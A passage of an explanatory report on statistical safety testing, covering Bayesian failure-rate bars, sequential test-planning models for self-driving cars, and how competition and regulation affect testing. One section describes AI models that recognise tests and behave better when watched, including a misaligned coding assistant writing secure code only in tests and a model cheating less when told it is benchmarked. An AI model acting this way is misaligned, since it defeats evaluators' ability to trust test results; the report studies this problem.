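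But if the failure comes late, this method makes the next test shorter than the original. After a failure on the 4,602nd demand, it requires only 2,033 more demands without a failure, which many regulators would find hard to accept.

Littlewood and Wright also object to the form of the bar. Being 99% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, and the bar doesn't limit how much higher. Their stricter rule instead uses the probability that the next n₀ demands will all go well. With the same uniform belief, software that has just passed its 4,602 demands has only about an 82% chance of getting through the next 1,000 without a failure.

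Morton and colleagues note that this rule can replace their own bar. With a nearly flat belief, three clean tests satisfy the ordinary 95% bar but leave only a 75% chance that the next test is clean. Raising that chance to 95% takes 19 clean tests. If an event occurs, the total rises to about 38.5, so the developer still has at least 19.5 tests to go, however late the event came. A late failure therefore never shortens testing under the stricter rule. The drawback is the extra testing, which would make a proof even less feasible for deaths on the road.

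Zhao and colleagues use a different method, which they call conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is 100 times safer than a human driver", rather than a full distribution. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

For a car with no deaths so far, the worst case puts the 90% exactly at the goal of 100 times safer and the other 10% just above the bar, where clean miles take longest to rule it out. The odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1, and about 69 million clean miles raise them to the 19 to 1 needed for 95% confidence. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence in the goal has starting odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million clean miles to reach 19 to 1. RAND's 275 million lies between the two, so the conservative method can require less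 testing than the classical one if there are good grounds for trusting the car beforehand.

A death during testing greatly increases the mileage that the conservative method requires. For a claim of about 4 deaths per billion miles, with 90% starting confidence, one death raises the requirement to 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform belief.

This prevents the trick with the variance, since the developer can no longer choose a convenient shape for its starting belief, but the developer may still be tempted to overstate the one number that remains. If it claims to be 95% confident that it has met its goal, it passes a 95% bar before any test driving. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that number on how many similar products, developed and checked in a similar way, later proved free of safety faults. Few such products existed for self-driving cars in 2020, and it is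 hard to say what would count as a similar product for a frontier AI model.

### When the product may recognise the test

All these methods assume that the product behaves the same way in tests as in use. Reactor software and cars normally do, unless someone has programmed them to cheat. Volkswagen, for example, programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and switch to a cleaner mode. An AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

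*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that has built a coding assistant and thinks it 50% likely to be misaligned, meaning that it would rather write code with security holes than secure code. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it finds no code with security holes. After release, people will use the assistant for 10,000 tasks.

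Suppose first that a misaligned assistant writes insecure code in 1% of tasks, whether or not it is being tested. It would almost never pass 1,000 tests in a row, so passing them all lowers the odds that it is misaligned from even to less than 1 in 20,000. This kind of reasoning supports the Poisson model.

Now suppose the assistant can always tell a test from real use and cares only about real use. It writes secure code in every test, as an aligned assistant would. A clean result is then equally likely whether or not the assistant is aligned, so the odds stay even however many tests it passes.

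If the assistant can't tell tests from real use, testing regains much of its value. A misaligned assistant must then behave badly at the same rate in both. In the simplest version of the example, its best rate is about 1 in 1,000, which gives it a 37% chance of passing and leads to about 10 security holes in use. By Bayes' rule, a clean result then lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to about 27%, still far above 1 in 20,000. With 10,000 tests, the assistant would still have a 37% chance of passing, but the expected number of holes in use would fall to about one.

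The paper warns against relying on this result in practice. A model may find ways of doing harm that testers can't detect, which is a worse problem than the one in the last section, where tests miss faults. It may also be unsure most of the time whether it is being tested, but occasionally see something that could only occur in real use. It can behave well until then, and extra tests will never catch it.

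Tests of a strategic model still have some value, even though a clean result no longer shows that the model is safe. A dangerous action in a test shows that the model is capable of it, and mistakes caused by lack of skill will show up whatever the model's aims.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Suspicion alone doesn't show that a model behaves differently. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) offers more direct evidence. The task gave the model an obvious opportunity to cheat, and Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, took it in 34% of runs. When the prompt also stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, the rate fell to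 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%.

The author calls the work very tentative, and it concerns one artificial task. But if the difference carried over to real use, a developer that measured 7% in an obvious test would be underestimating the true rate by a factor of nearly five, and more tests of the same kind would make it more confident in that estimate without correcting the error.

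## Deciding how many tests to run next

A developer usually doesn't have to settle its whole test programme in advance. It can run a few tests, look at the results and then decide how many to run next. Morton and colleagues modelled this decision in a 2018 paper in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Vehicles*. In their model, a developer of self-driving cars decides at the start of each quarter how many road tests to run. It wants to meet the safety bar so that it can sell the car, and it wants few hazardous events during testing.

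### The parts of the model

The state consists of N, the number of tests the developer has run so far, and K, the number of events in those tests. The true event rate is hidden, which usually makes such problems very hard to solve because the planner has to track an entire probability distribution. Here the Gamma belief depends only on K and N, so the planner can track just those two numbers. The problem is therefore a Markov decision process, in which the best choice depends only on the current state, not on how the developer reached it.

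Without outside evidence, the model sets α = K and β = N. This works only after at least one event has been recorded, because a record with no events would make the developer certain that the rate is zero.

The action is n, the number of tests to run next quarter. If k events occur in them, the record becomes K + k events in N + n tests. The developer picks a number η between 0 and 1 to express how much it cares about meeting the safety bar relative to avoiding events. It gets a reward of η if the new record meets the bar and a penalty of 1 − η for each of the k events. Only the ratio η/(1 − η) affects the decision. Meeting the bar is worth as much as avoiding 19 events at η = 0.95, and 99 events at η = 0.99.

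The value of a record in quarter t, written U(K, N, t), follows from a Bellman recursion, which defines the value of a decision now in terms of the decisions that come after it:

U(K, N, t) = max over n of E[ η·B(K + k, N + n) − (1 − η)k + γ·U(K + k, N + n, t + 1) ]

B is 1 if the record meets the bar and 0 if it doesn't, γ is the discount factor, and E means the average over the possible values of k. The future value U is zero once the record has met the bar or the last quarter has passed.

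A computer solves this backward, starting with the last quarter. There is no future to consider in that quarter, so the computer can work out the best n for every possible record. It then uses those values to find the best n in the quarter before, and so on back to the first. The result is a table giving the number of tests for every record and every quarter. Morton and colleagues call this a closed-loop policy because each step depends on the results of the previous one.

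### How many events to expect

To average over k, the developer needs the probability of each number of events. The paper's equation 9 uses a negative binomial distribution with shape nK and parameter N/(N + 1). This is correct for a single test, and Lancaster University's *Week 3*, a set of teaching notes on Bayesian prediction, derives the same result. For several tests, it is correct only if each test has its own event rate, drawn independently from the developer's belief distribution. But the rest of the model assumes that all the tests share one unknown rate, which is why the developer can learn about it by counting events.

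With a shared rate λ, the count in n tests is Poisson with mean nλ. Averaging this over a Gamma belief gives

P(k events) = [Γ(α + k) / (k! Γ(α))] × [β/(β + n)]^α × [n/(β + n)]^k

This is also a negative binomial distribution, but with shape α and second parameter β/(β + n), so the number of tests changes only the second parameter. The predictive formula in *Shrinkage priors for nonparametric Bayesian prediction of nonhomogeneous Poisson processes* (2020) has the same structure.

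The difference can be large. Take a developer with two events in one test that wants to know its chance of four clean tests in a row. Equation 9 gives (1/2)^8, or 1 in 256. The shared-rate formula gives (1/5)², or 1 in 25. One can check the second answer by running the tests one at a time and updating the belief after each:

(1/2)² × (2/3)² × (3/4)² × (4/5)² = 1/25

Each clean test makes the next one more likely to be clean, because it suggests that the product is better than its record. Equation 9 doesn't account for this within a batch, so it gives four tests in one quarter a much lower chance of all being clean than the same four tests spread over four quarters.

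Both formulas predict the same average number of events, nK/N, so equation 9 gives the right expected penalty. But it makes the spread too narrow, as if good and bad luck largely cancelled out over a large batch. It therefore understates the chance of meeting the bar for developers with bad records and can overstate it for those with good ones. For example, suppose outside evidence gives a belief with mean 0.5 and variance 0.1, and the bar is a rate of 1 with 95% confidence. Equation 9 then gives twenty tests a 93% chance of meeting the bar, but the chance is only 81% with a shared rate.

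### One quarter to prove the product safe

Morton and colleagues first consider a developer that looks only one quarter ahead (γ = 0) and whose observed rate is already worse than the bar. They ask how large the reward, measured in events, must be before any such developer should test at all. The second column below gives their answers, and the third gives a new calculation with a shared rate.

| Required confidence | Published reward ratio | Ratio with a shared rate |
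|---|---|---|
| 90% | 350 | 87 |
| 95% | 1,800 | 157 |
| 99% | 25,200 | 312 |

The case of two events in one test shows where the gap comes from. At 95% confidence, four clean tests would meet the bar. Four tests would bring eight events on average, so by equation 9 the reward must be worth at least 8 × 256, or about 2,050 events. With a shared rate, the required reward for the same four tests is only 8 × 25 = 200 events. Running seven tests lowers it slightly further, to about 180. The record would then meet the bar with up to two new events, which has a 7.9% chance, and the tests would bring 14 events on average.

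Equation 9 reproduces all three published ratios. For example, it gives 1,800 for a developer with five events in four tests that would run eight more. So the program behind the results almost certainly used this formula, and the problem isn't just a misprint in the text.

Morton and colleagues conclude that a developer with a bad record should not try to prove its product safe all at once, because no realistic manufacturer would care so little about hazardous events, especially deaths. The correction weakens this argument. If a company puts the cost of an event at $10 million, the published figure of 1,800 events comes to $18 billion, but the corrected figure of 157 comes to less than $1.6 billion, and a successful driverless taxi service might well be worth that much. For disengagements, which cost a company very little, even the published ratios are not absurd.

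The starting belief matters about as much as the correction. The nearly flat belief with α = 1 adds one imaginary event to the record, which raises the required reward for two events in one test from about 180 to about 2,000, even with a shared rate. The second figure is close to the one from equation 9 only by coincidence. No particular ratio is therefore very reliable, but a developer with a bad record and one quarter left needs a large reward in every version.

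### What a second quarter adds

A developer with more time can stop after bad results and continue after mildly disappointing ones. A two-quarter example, again with a shared rate, shows how much this flexibility is worth. The bar is 1 with 95% confidence, η is 0.95, and the starting belief has mean 0.5 and variance 0.1, as in Morton and colleagues' main example. Meeting the bar is worth 19 events.

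Suppose first that only one quarter is left. A single test has a 63% chance of being clean, which would meet the bar, and it brings half an event on average. Its value is 0.634 × 19 − 0.5, or about 11.5. Five tests would meet the bar with up to three events. They have a 74% chance of doing so but bring 2.5 events on average. Their value is also about 11.5, so the developer has almost no reason to prefer either plan.

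Suppose the developer now has a second quarter and a discount factor of 1. If it starts with a single test, there is a 26% chance of one event. The best next step is then to run four more tests, and this second attempt is worth 9.3. There is an 8% chance of two events, in which case four more tests are still the best choice and are worth 2.3. After three or more events, the developer should stop. These second attempts raise the value of starting with a single test to 14.2. Starting with five tests is worth only 12.4, because the developer pays for all five before it learns anything.

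### Patience and the size of test batches

Morton and colleagues solved a five-quarter version of this problem for three discount factors. The table shows what the developer should do in the first quarter.

| Discount factor per quarter | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of tests, where there is any testing | 3.20 | 2.44 | 2.16 |
| Share of records below the bar where there is any testing | 9% | 11% | 13% |

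A patient developer runs smaller batches but also tests with worse records. Multiplying the two rows gives 0.29, 0.27 and 0.28 tests per record, so patience barely changes the total number of tests in the first quarter and mostly spreads them over more records.

Testing extends to developers with worse records because they need several quarters of small batches to recover, and the reward comes only at the end. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward four quarters away is worth a sixteenth of its full value, which rarely justifies the incidents along the way.

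The batches are smaller for two reasons. The first is that the developer can learn from one batch before running more tests, as in the two-quarter example. The second, as Morton and colleagues point out, is that a developer with a discount factor of 1 loses nothing by leaving much of its testing until the last quarter. This second reason is largely a product of the model. A real developer pays its engineers while it waits, and it doesn't usually have a final quarter in which a late result is as good as an early one.

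The discount factors also differ more than they appear to, because they apply to each quarter. A company that values a release 10% less for each year of delay has a quarterly factor of about 0.97, so most companies belong near the right-hand column unless they expect to lose their market within months.

In the model, an impatient developer gives up on bad products sooner because it can earn nothing from a product that doesn't meet the bar. Where nobody enforces a bar, an impatient developer could also release the product anyway.

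The exact numbers depend on equation 9 and would change with a shared rate. Small first batches would probably still have an advantage, since they also have one in the corrected example. Morton and colleagues released their code, so this should be easy to check.

### Carrying on after a bad record

With η = 0.95 and no outside evidence or expected improvement, testing is never the best choice in the five-quarter model when the observed rate is above the bar. This rule probably still holds after the correction. Having several quarters reduces the reward a developer needs, but a reward of 19 events is far below even the corrected one-quarter ratios.

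Outside evidence can override the rule, as it did in the two-quarter example. After two events in one test, the observed rate is twice the bar. But the developer started with evidence equivalent to 2.5 events in 5 tests, so its mean estimate is now 0.75 events per test, which is below the bar, and it should run four more tests even if no further quarter follows.

Morton and colleagues treat expected improvement in a similar way, assuming that engineers find and repair faults during testing. Between quarters, the model draws a random improvement of zero, one or two units, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in their example, and multiplies it by the number of tests. Each unit has the same effect on the forecast of future events as one extra clean test. The improvement doesn't count towards the safety bar, which still depends on the real test results.

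A modest improvement can make a large difference. Suppose a developer has seen two events in one test and has no outside evidence. An improvement of two units reduces the expected number of events per test from 2 to 0.67. With a shared rate, it also raises the chance of four clean tests from 4% to 18% and lowers the reward needed to justify a last attempt from about 180 events to less than 15. A developer with η = 0.95 should then make that attempt.

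Morton and colleagues list six conditions that make it more likely that testing is worth continuing after many hazardous events:

- The developer has run few tests, so the true rate is still very uncertain.
- Many quarters remain for testing.
- The reward for meeting the bar is high compared with the penalty for an event.
- The product is likely to improve.
- Earlier evidence suggests that the product is safer than its test record.
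- The discount factor is close to 1.

The first condition is the easiest for an outsider to check, and it has a strong effect. Two events in one test and twenty events in ten tests both give an observed rate of twice the bar. Without outside evidence, the chance that the true rate is below the bar is 26% in the first case and about 0.3% in the second, so a developer can reasonably attribute only the first result to bad luck.

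The fourth and fifth conditions are easier to abuse, because they rest on the developer's own opinion of its engineers and its earlier evidence. After a crash, a company will nearly always believe it has found and fixed the cause. A sceptical outsider could ask it to forecast the improvement as a number before the next batch, and then compare the forecast with the results. The third condition is more troubling, since a developer can satisfy it by caring little about the people its tests might hurt.

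The paper also proves that if a record is too bad to justify testing, so is any record with the same number of tests and more events. The proof uses equation 9, but the result also holds for the last quarter with a shared rate, because extra events still make success less likely and further events more likely. The developer can therefore decide in advance how many events would rule out further testing after each number of completed tests, which makes it harder for it to rationalize one more attempt after an accident.

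### When to test most

Testing should be heaviest when the observed event rate is low but the developer has not run enough tests to be sure that the true rate is low. Morton and colleagues found this pattern with η = 0.99 and 95% confidence. For example, a developer with one event in two tests and a developer with four events in eight tests have both observed half the maximum acceptable rate. Without outside evidence, the developer with eight tests is already 96% confident that its true rate is below the maximum and can stop, while the developer with two tests is only 86% confident and has good reason to expect that further tests will go well.

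This advice doesn't depend much on the choice of formula. A developer with a good, short record has a high chance of earning the reward and expects few incidents while earning it. One with a long, bad record has little chance of meeting the bar and would cause many incidents by trying. The exact size of the best batch is less certain, since equation 9 can overestimate how reliably a large batch will confirm a good record.

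Under the model, a developer runs the most tests on the products that look safest because these are field tests, where every event may injure somebody. A developer with a worrying record can still work in simulation or on a closed track, and return to the road when it has reason to expect better results.

### Tests that cost money

The model counts the events a test causes but no price for running it. Adding a price of c per test would only require the recursion to subtract a further c times n from the value of running n tests. This would break the near-tie between one test and five in the final quarter of the two-quarter example, since five tests would cost five times as much.

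Leaving out testing costs matters more for AI models tested in a closed laboratory. If an unsafe answer does no harm there, the penalty per event is close to zero and η is close to 1. Under the decision model, more testing is then worthwhile after almost any record of test results, because another batch adds almost no penalty and might succeed. In practice, the developer would have to set the limit based on staff and computing costs and delay.

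In *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) treat test time as a cost and use one shared rate for the whole test. Before testing, they choose the number of vehicle-days and the maximum number of disengagements the car can have and still pass. Their starting belief comes from two years of California test data, mainly from Waymo.

One way to choose a test plan is to balance four quantities: the chance that a car that passes is worse than the standard, the chance that a car that fails was good enough, the overall chance of passing, and the test time. In one example, the first risk is kept to 8.6% and the second below 10%. The shortest suitable plan takes 1,302 vehicle-days, or about 273,000 miles at the assumed daily distance. It allows up to 21 disengagements and gives the car a 76% chance of passing. A plan that allows no disengagements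 would be far shorter, but the car would have only about a 25% chance of passing.

The 8.6% risk depends heavily on Waymo's earlier data. A car exactly at the limit of 0.016 disengagements per vehicle-day would have about 21 disengagements during this test, so it would pass more than half the time. Most of the confidence therefore comes from the earlier data, and a developer without such data could not use the same plan and claim the same risk.

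Zheng and colleagues fill one gap in the earlier model but lose one of its strengths. Their developer fixes the testing plan at the start and can't run a small batch, then use the results to choose the next one. A model that filled the gap and kept this strength would be more useful than either existing model, and nothing in the mathematics seems to prevent it.

### Which tests, and in what order

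Counting events also discards information about when and where they happened. Three failures in a row give the same K as three spread over a year. Salako and Zhao, who allow failures to depend on one another, find that consecutive failures require more further testing than the same number of scattered failures. A developer that uses only K and N could therefore return to the road too soon after a cluster of failures.

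The model also treats all tests as interchangeable, but a developer has to decide what to test as well as how much. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020) address this choice for fleets of self-driving vehicles in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*. They monitor several vehicles in operation, estimate how accident risk is changing, and shift test effort in response. Their feedback loop could complement a rule for the number of tests, since a hundred well-chosen tests may reveal more than a thousand on familiar roads.

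### A world without rivals or a responsive regulator

In the model, the developer gets the same reward for meeting the bar whether it is first to market or fifth. Morton and colleagues mention the wish to be first as a reason for impatience, but the model can represent this wish only as a lower discount factor. That is a rough substitute, because a discount factor reduces the reward by the same proportion every quarter, whereas a rival's launch can remove much of it at once. The rival may also speed up when it sees the developer testing more.

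The model's regulator doesn't react to a fatal crash either. Its standard stays the same, and the developer can book another batch of tests for the next quarter. A real regulator might demand more evidence or suspend testing, which would make each crash more harmful to the developer than the penalty of 1 − η implies. The error is greatest for developers with bad records, since one more crash could end their programme. Those who follow the model may therefore continue when they should stop.

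## How rivals change the amount of testing

A rival can raise the cost of delaying a release to test. In the two-outcome model, a perfect test that costs d is worth running when the developer estimates the chance of harm at between d/50 and 1 − d/100. When d is 5, that range is 10% to 95%. If a competitor is about to launch and the delay raises d to 20, the range shrinks to 40% to 80%. A developer that estimates the risk at 30% would test in the first case but sell the product untested in the second. When d is above about 33, the test isn't worth running at any level of estimated risk.

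A fixed cost of 20 is a crude way to represent a rival, because a developer that drops its product after a bad result has no sales to lose. If the test itself still costs 5, but the delay takes 15% of revenue only when the developer goes on to sell, testing is worthwhile when the chance that the product is unsafe is between 31% and 94%. The rival barely changes the upper limit, so it mainly tempts developers that think their product is probably safe to skip the test. The delay would have to take at least 85% of revenue for testing never to be worthwhile, whatever the risk.

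Much of that lost revenue is not a loss to society. If the rival's product is equally good and safe, customers buy it instead, and the money goes to another company. The test still costs society about 5, so it is worth running from 10% upward. A developer whose belief is between 10% and 31% therefore skips a test that society would want, even if it is fully liable for the harm its product does.

Both calculations leave out the rival's response. If two companies skip their tests to get ahead, they both take on the risk without gaining a lead.

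### A race in which both sides would prefer safety

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two teams that need W rounds of work to reach a large prize B. A team that follows safety procedures advances at speed 1. A team that skips them advances at a higher speed s, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. When the race is short, the prize outweighs any earnings along the way, and each team's average payoff per round is roughly as follows.

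| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team earns | B/2W | 0 |
| Unsafe team earns | (1 − p)sB/W | (1 − p)sB/2W |

Teams that finish together split the prize, and an unsafe team always beats a safe one. The payoffs include the speed s because a faster race takes fewer rounds, which makes the prize per round larger.

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when (1 − p)s is less than 1, or p is above 1 − 1/s. But teams in the model imitate whoever is doing well, and safe behaviour tends to spread only if it earns more on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Adding up each row of the table gives B/2W for safety and 3(1 − p)sB/2W for skipping it, so safety earns more when p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

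Between these two limits, both teams would earn more if both were safe, but unsafe behaviour takes over. If skipping safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast, this happens at risks between 33% and 78%. For example, at a risk of 60% and with B/W set to 100, two safe teams earn 50 each per round, and two unsafe teams earn 30 each. But a team that skips safety against a safe rival earns 60 and leaves the rival with nothing.

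At the top of the band, above a risk of 67%, skipping safety against a safe rival earns less than 50, so a team that trusted its rival to stay safe would do the same. Good information about what the rival is doing could solve the problem in that range. Below 67%, a team gains by skipping safety even when it is certain that its rival won't.

More competitors widen the band, because it takes only one unsafe team to win the race. For N teams, the upper limit is 1 − 1/(N·H·s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. At s = 1.5, the upper limit rises from 78% for two teams to 88% for three and 94% for five, while the lower limit stays at 33%.

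That lower limit is somewhat doubtful because it depends on the model counting the prize per round, which makes teams that finish sooner better off even if the prize is no bigger. If teams cared only about the size of the prize, two safe teams would always do better than two unsafe ones, and the band would run from 0 to 67% whatever the speed advantage. The model also assumes that a disaster hurts only the racers. If it hurt outsiders too, safety would be better for society at risks well below 33%.

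The result can reverse when the prize is far away and teams earn most of their money from current sales. In one of the paper's examples, safety costs each team a quarter of the market's revenue per round, and nobody checks for unsafe work. Both teams would earn more by skipping safety if the risk is below 50%. Yet teams that stay safe as long as their rival does can compete with unsafe teams at any risk above 25%. When the risk is between 25% and 50%, the teams are more cautious than their own profits justify.

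### When the first to release keeps the customers

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a safety test, whereas the teams in Han and colleagues' model either follow safety procedures or don't. Two companies can each release a product now, or test it privately and decide in the next period whether to release it. An early release reveals whether the product is safe, and the company can withdraw it if it isn't. If the product is safe, the company that released first keeps a share k of the market when its rival enters, where k is more than half.

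Suppose that the test is perfect and that an untested release loses money on average in the first period. The two companies then earn the most together if both wait. But each has something to gain from going first:

gain from going first = δ × P(both products are safe) × (k − 1/2)

Here δ is the weight on the second period. The head start matters only if both products are safe, because otherwise they do not compete later.

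If this gain is larger than the expected loss from an untested release, both companies release immediately, whatever they expect the other to do. If it is less than half the loss, both wait. If it is between half the loss and the full loss, each company does what it expects the other to do, because two companies that release together split the market and therefore the expected loss, so each stands to lose less than if it released alone. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out.

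An example shows how large the first-mover advantage must be for companies to release untested products. Suppose each product is 55% likely to be unsafe, an unsafe product costs its maker as much as a safe one earns, and the two periods count equally. The expected loss from releasing an untested product is then 10% of what a safe product earns in one period. If the risks of the two products have a correlation of 0.5, there is a 33% chance that both are safe. The companies wait if the first mover would keep less than 65% of the market, and they release untested if it would keep more than 81%. If the risks were independent, these thresholds would be 75% and 99%.

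Similar products make premature release more likely. Choi and colleagues think this matters for AI because so many systems are built on a few underlying models.

When tests are less reliable, similarity can also have the opposite effect. A company can then learn about its own product's safety from a rival's release, without releasing the product itself, so each may wait for the other to go first. Both can end up waiting even when their joint profit would be higher if at least one of them released and learned from it. In the version of the model with equal stakes, premature release is the main problem when the danger is moderate, but excessive waiting becomes the main problem as the product becomes more likely to be unsafe. When the probability that it is unsafe exceeds about 73%, neither company releases in the first period, whether they compete or coordinate.

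"Excessive" here means more than is best for the companies' profits. If an unsafe product could severely harm the public, society would usually want both companies to wait, and free-riding on a rival's release would do little harm.

### The contest and the shared danger

A company in a race has two reasons to move too fast. It wants to beat its rivals to the prize, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Gan (2026) separates these reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a model of three AI labs in which a catastrophe at any one destroys the business of all three.

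The inputs are illustrative. Gan takes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and an 18-month final stretch of development from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs put half their computing power into making models more capable.

The model asks how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab accepts it. Gan measures this as a cut in cumulative hazard, the monthly risks added up over the whole period. If one rule bound all the labs, they would accept a month's delay for a cut equal to r, the monthly discount rate, which is 0.25%. A racing lab requires

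N·r + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, κ is how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3%, or 33 times as much. The contest accounts for 7.5 points of it. However, that figure is largely built in, because Gan chose κ to produce the assumed speed.

Removing one force at a time is more informative.

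| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of final stretch | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds, but still competes for the prize | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but each lab counts only its share of the danger | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

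Removing either the prize or a lab's disregard for some of the danger it adds slows the labs greatly, because the two effects multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it adds will accept that danger for a prize a third as large.

Which of the two forces matters more depends on which one Gan removes first. The contest explains 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first and 39% if it is removed second, an average of 65%. That average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. If the chance is below about 12%, labs would not race at the assumed speed, however strong the contest. The model therefore gives little support for any precise estimate of how much of the danger comes from rivalry.

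In this model, if one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals also slow down, from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that would come from all three labs following the rule.

Safety work can also lead labs to race harder. In Gan's model, labs normally devote 5% of their computing power to safety. When Gan raises this to 25% for all of them, they respond by putting 75% into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Gan doesn't model testing separately, but a developer that finds its product safer than expected might react the same way.

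### What people do in a race

All of these models assume how companies react to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people react instead. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

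A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a speed advantage of 1.5, these three levels fall below, inside and above the band in Han and colleagues' model. The final analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

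The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. People chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90% (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations), although the researchers' analysis of the game predicted a switch towards safer play between those levels. People's general taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. One caption reports more unsafe play at the higher risks, while the regressions and the discussion point to less.

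After a rival chose Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same in the next round were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. This was the clearest finding, and it came from exploratory analysis.

The evidence for the effect in the title, that people cut corners because they are behind, is much weaker than the evidence that they copy a rival's corner-cutting. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third in one full specification (p = 0.048). Without a control for the player's first move, the effect was slightly smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.11). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

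Even the copying is only an association, since both players' choices depend on everything that has happened in the game. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show whether people would have played more safely without one. The participants were online volunteers playing for points, and their choices did not harm outsiders.

Evidence from real industries is hard to interpret because the most valuable projects attract the most rivals and may also be the most difficult. *Race to the Bottom* (2025), by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, addresses this problem in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and the first team to publish gets most of the credit. A public database records objective measures of each structure's quality. Hill and Stein found that the most promising proteins attracted more competition, and that teams finished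 them faster but less well. The pattern was weaker among publicly funded groups with less to gain from being first, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain it. This is good evidence that racing reduces care in real work, though a poor protein structure is far less dangerous than an unsafe car, and other scientists can improve it later.

### Competition that rewards safety

Tsoy reaches a more hopeful result for companies that build on someone else's AI model. For example, suppose competing travel agencies use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. In Tsoy's model, such accidents work like a production cost, and an agency that prevents them can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals.

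A company that invests in safety wins customers from its rivals, so each company invests more than would maximise the industry's total profit. Suppose the similarity of their products is measured from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfect substitutes). At 0.8, the incentive to reduce accident costs is 1.7 times the level that would be best for joint profit when there are two companies, and 3.7 times when there are five.

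This comparison is with an industry that coordinates its investments, not with one that has fewer competitors. By the same formulas, a company's incentive to invest is 15% lower with one close rival than with none, and 46% lower with four. Each company sells less when it has more competitors, so it saves less by making each sale safer. The AI provider can make up for this because its safety work benefits all its customers at once, so it gains more from that work when it has more customers. Total investment in safety may therefore fall at first as companies enter the market and rise later.

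Customers can also reward testing directly if they can tell which products have passed. In the simple model, where a rival has raised the cost of the test to 20, if customers pay 15 more for a product with a credible pass, testing beats selling untested whenever the developer puts the risk above 14%, instead of 40%. A premium of 20 covers the whole cost of the test, so the developer has no reason to sell untested, however confident it is. A rival without a test result would then be the one losing sales. The premium depends on customers believing the result and caring about the danger the test covers.

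### What tips a market one way or the other

How competition affects testing depends mostly on who suffers from a failure and whether they can take their business elsewhere. The companies Tsoy describes invest in safety because accidents cost them money. If the harm falls on outsiders or appears only years later, a competitor gains nothing by preventing it but still loses time to testing.

How long a lead lasts also matters. A company loses little by finishing its tests if it can catch up next quarter, but it may lose most of the market if it expects the first mover to keep 80% of the customers. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect lasting leads in AI: data from users improves a model, customers find it hard to switch, and a lab with better models can use them to build the next ones faster. But they also cite Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the advantage from user data may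 be weak when rivals can get the same data or when more of it soon stops helping. In Gan's model, the contest disappears if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, because no lab can then get ahead.

More rivals usually mean less testing when the winner takes most of the prize. In a market with many small, repeated sales, their effect is less predictable. A company that can see its rival testing has less reason to fear being undercut, but the experiment suggests that people who see a rival cut corners are more likely to do the same.

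These features can differ between two tests of the same product. Competition probably encourages an AI developer to test for wrong answers, crashes and other failures that paying customers notice. It also discourages slow tests for rare dangers to the public, especially just before a launch. A company can therefore truthfully say that its rivals push it to test more, even if it tests too little for the most harmful failures.

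## How approval rules and test mandates change the choice

Competition gives developers little reason to run slow tests for rare dangers to the public. A regulator can try to change that by ordering tests, setting a minimum level of safety, fining companies that fall short, delaying release, or keeping products off the market until they pass an approval test. It can also require a limited release first, such as a trial on a small group. These rules affect different parts of the developer's decision, and some change its behaviour much less than they appear to.

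### Ordering tests or ordering safety

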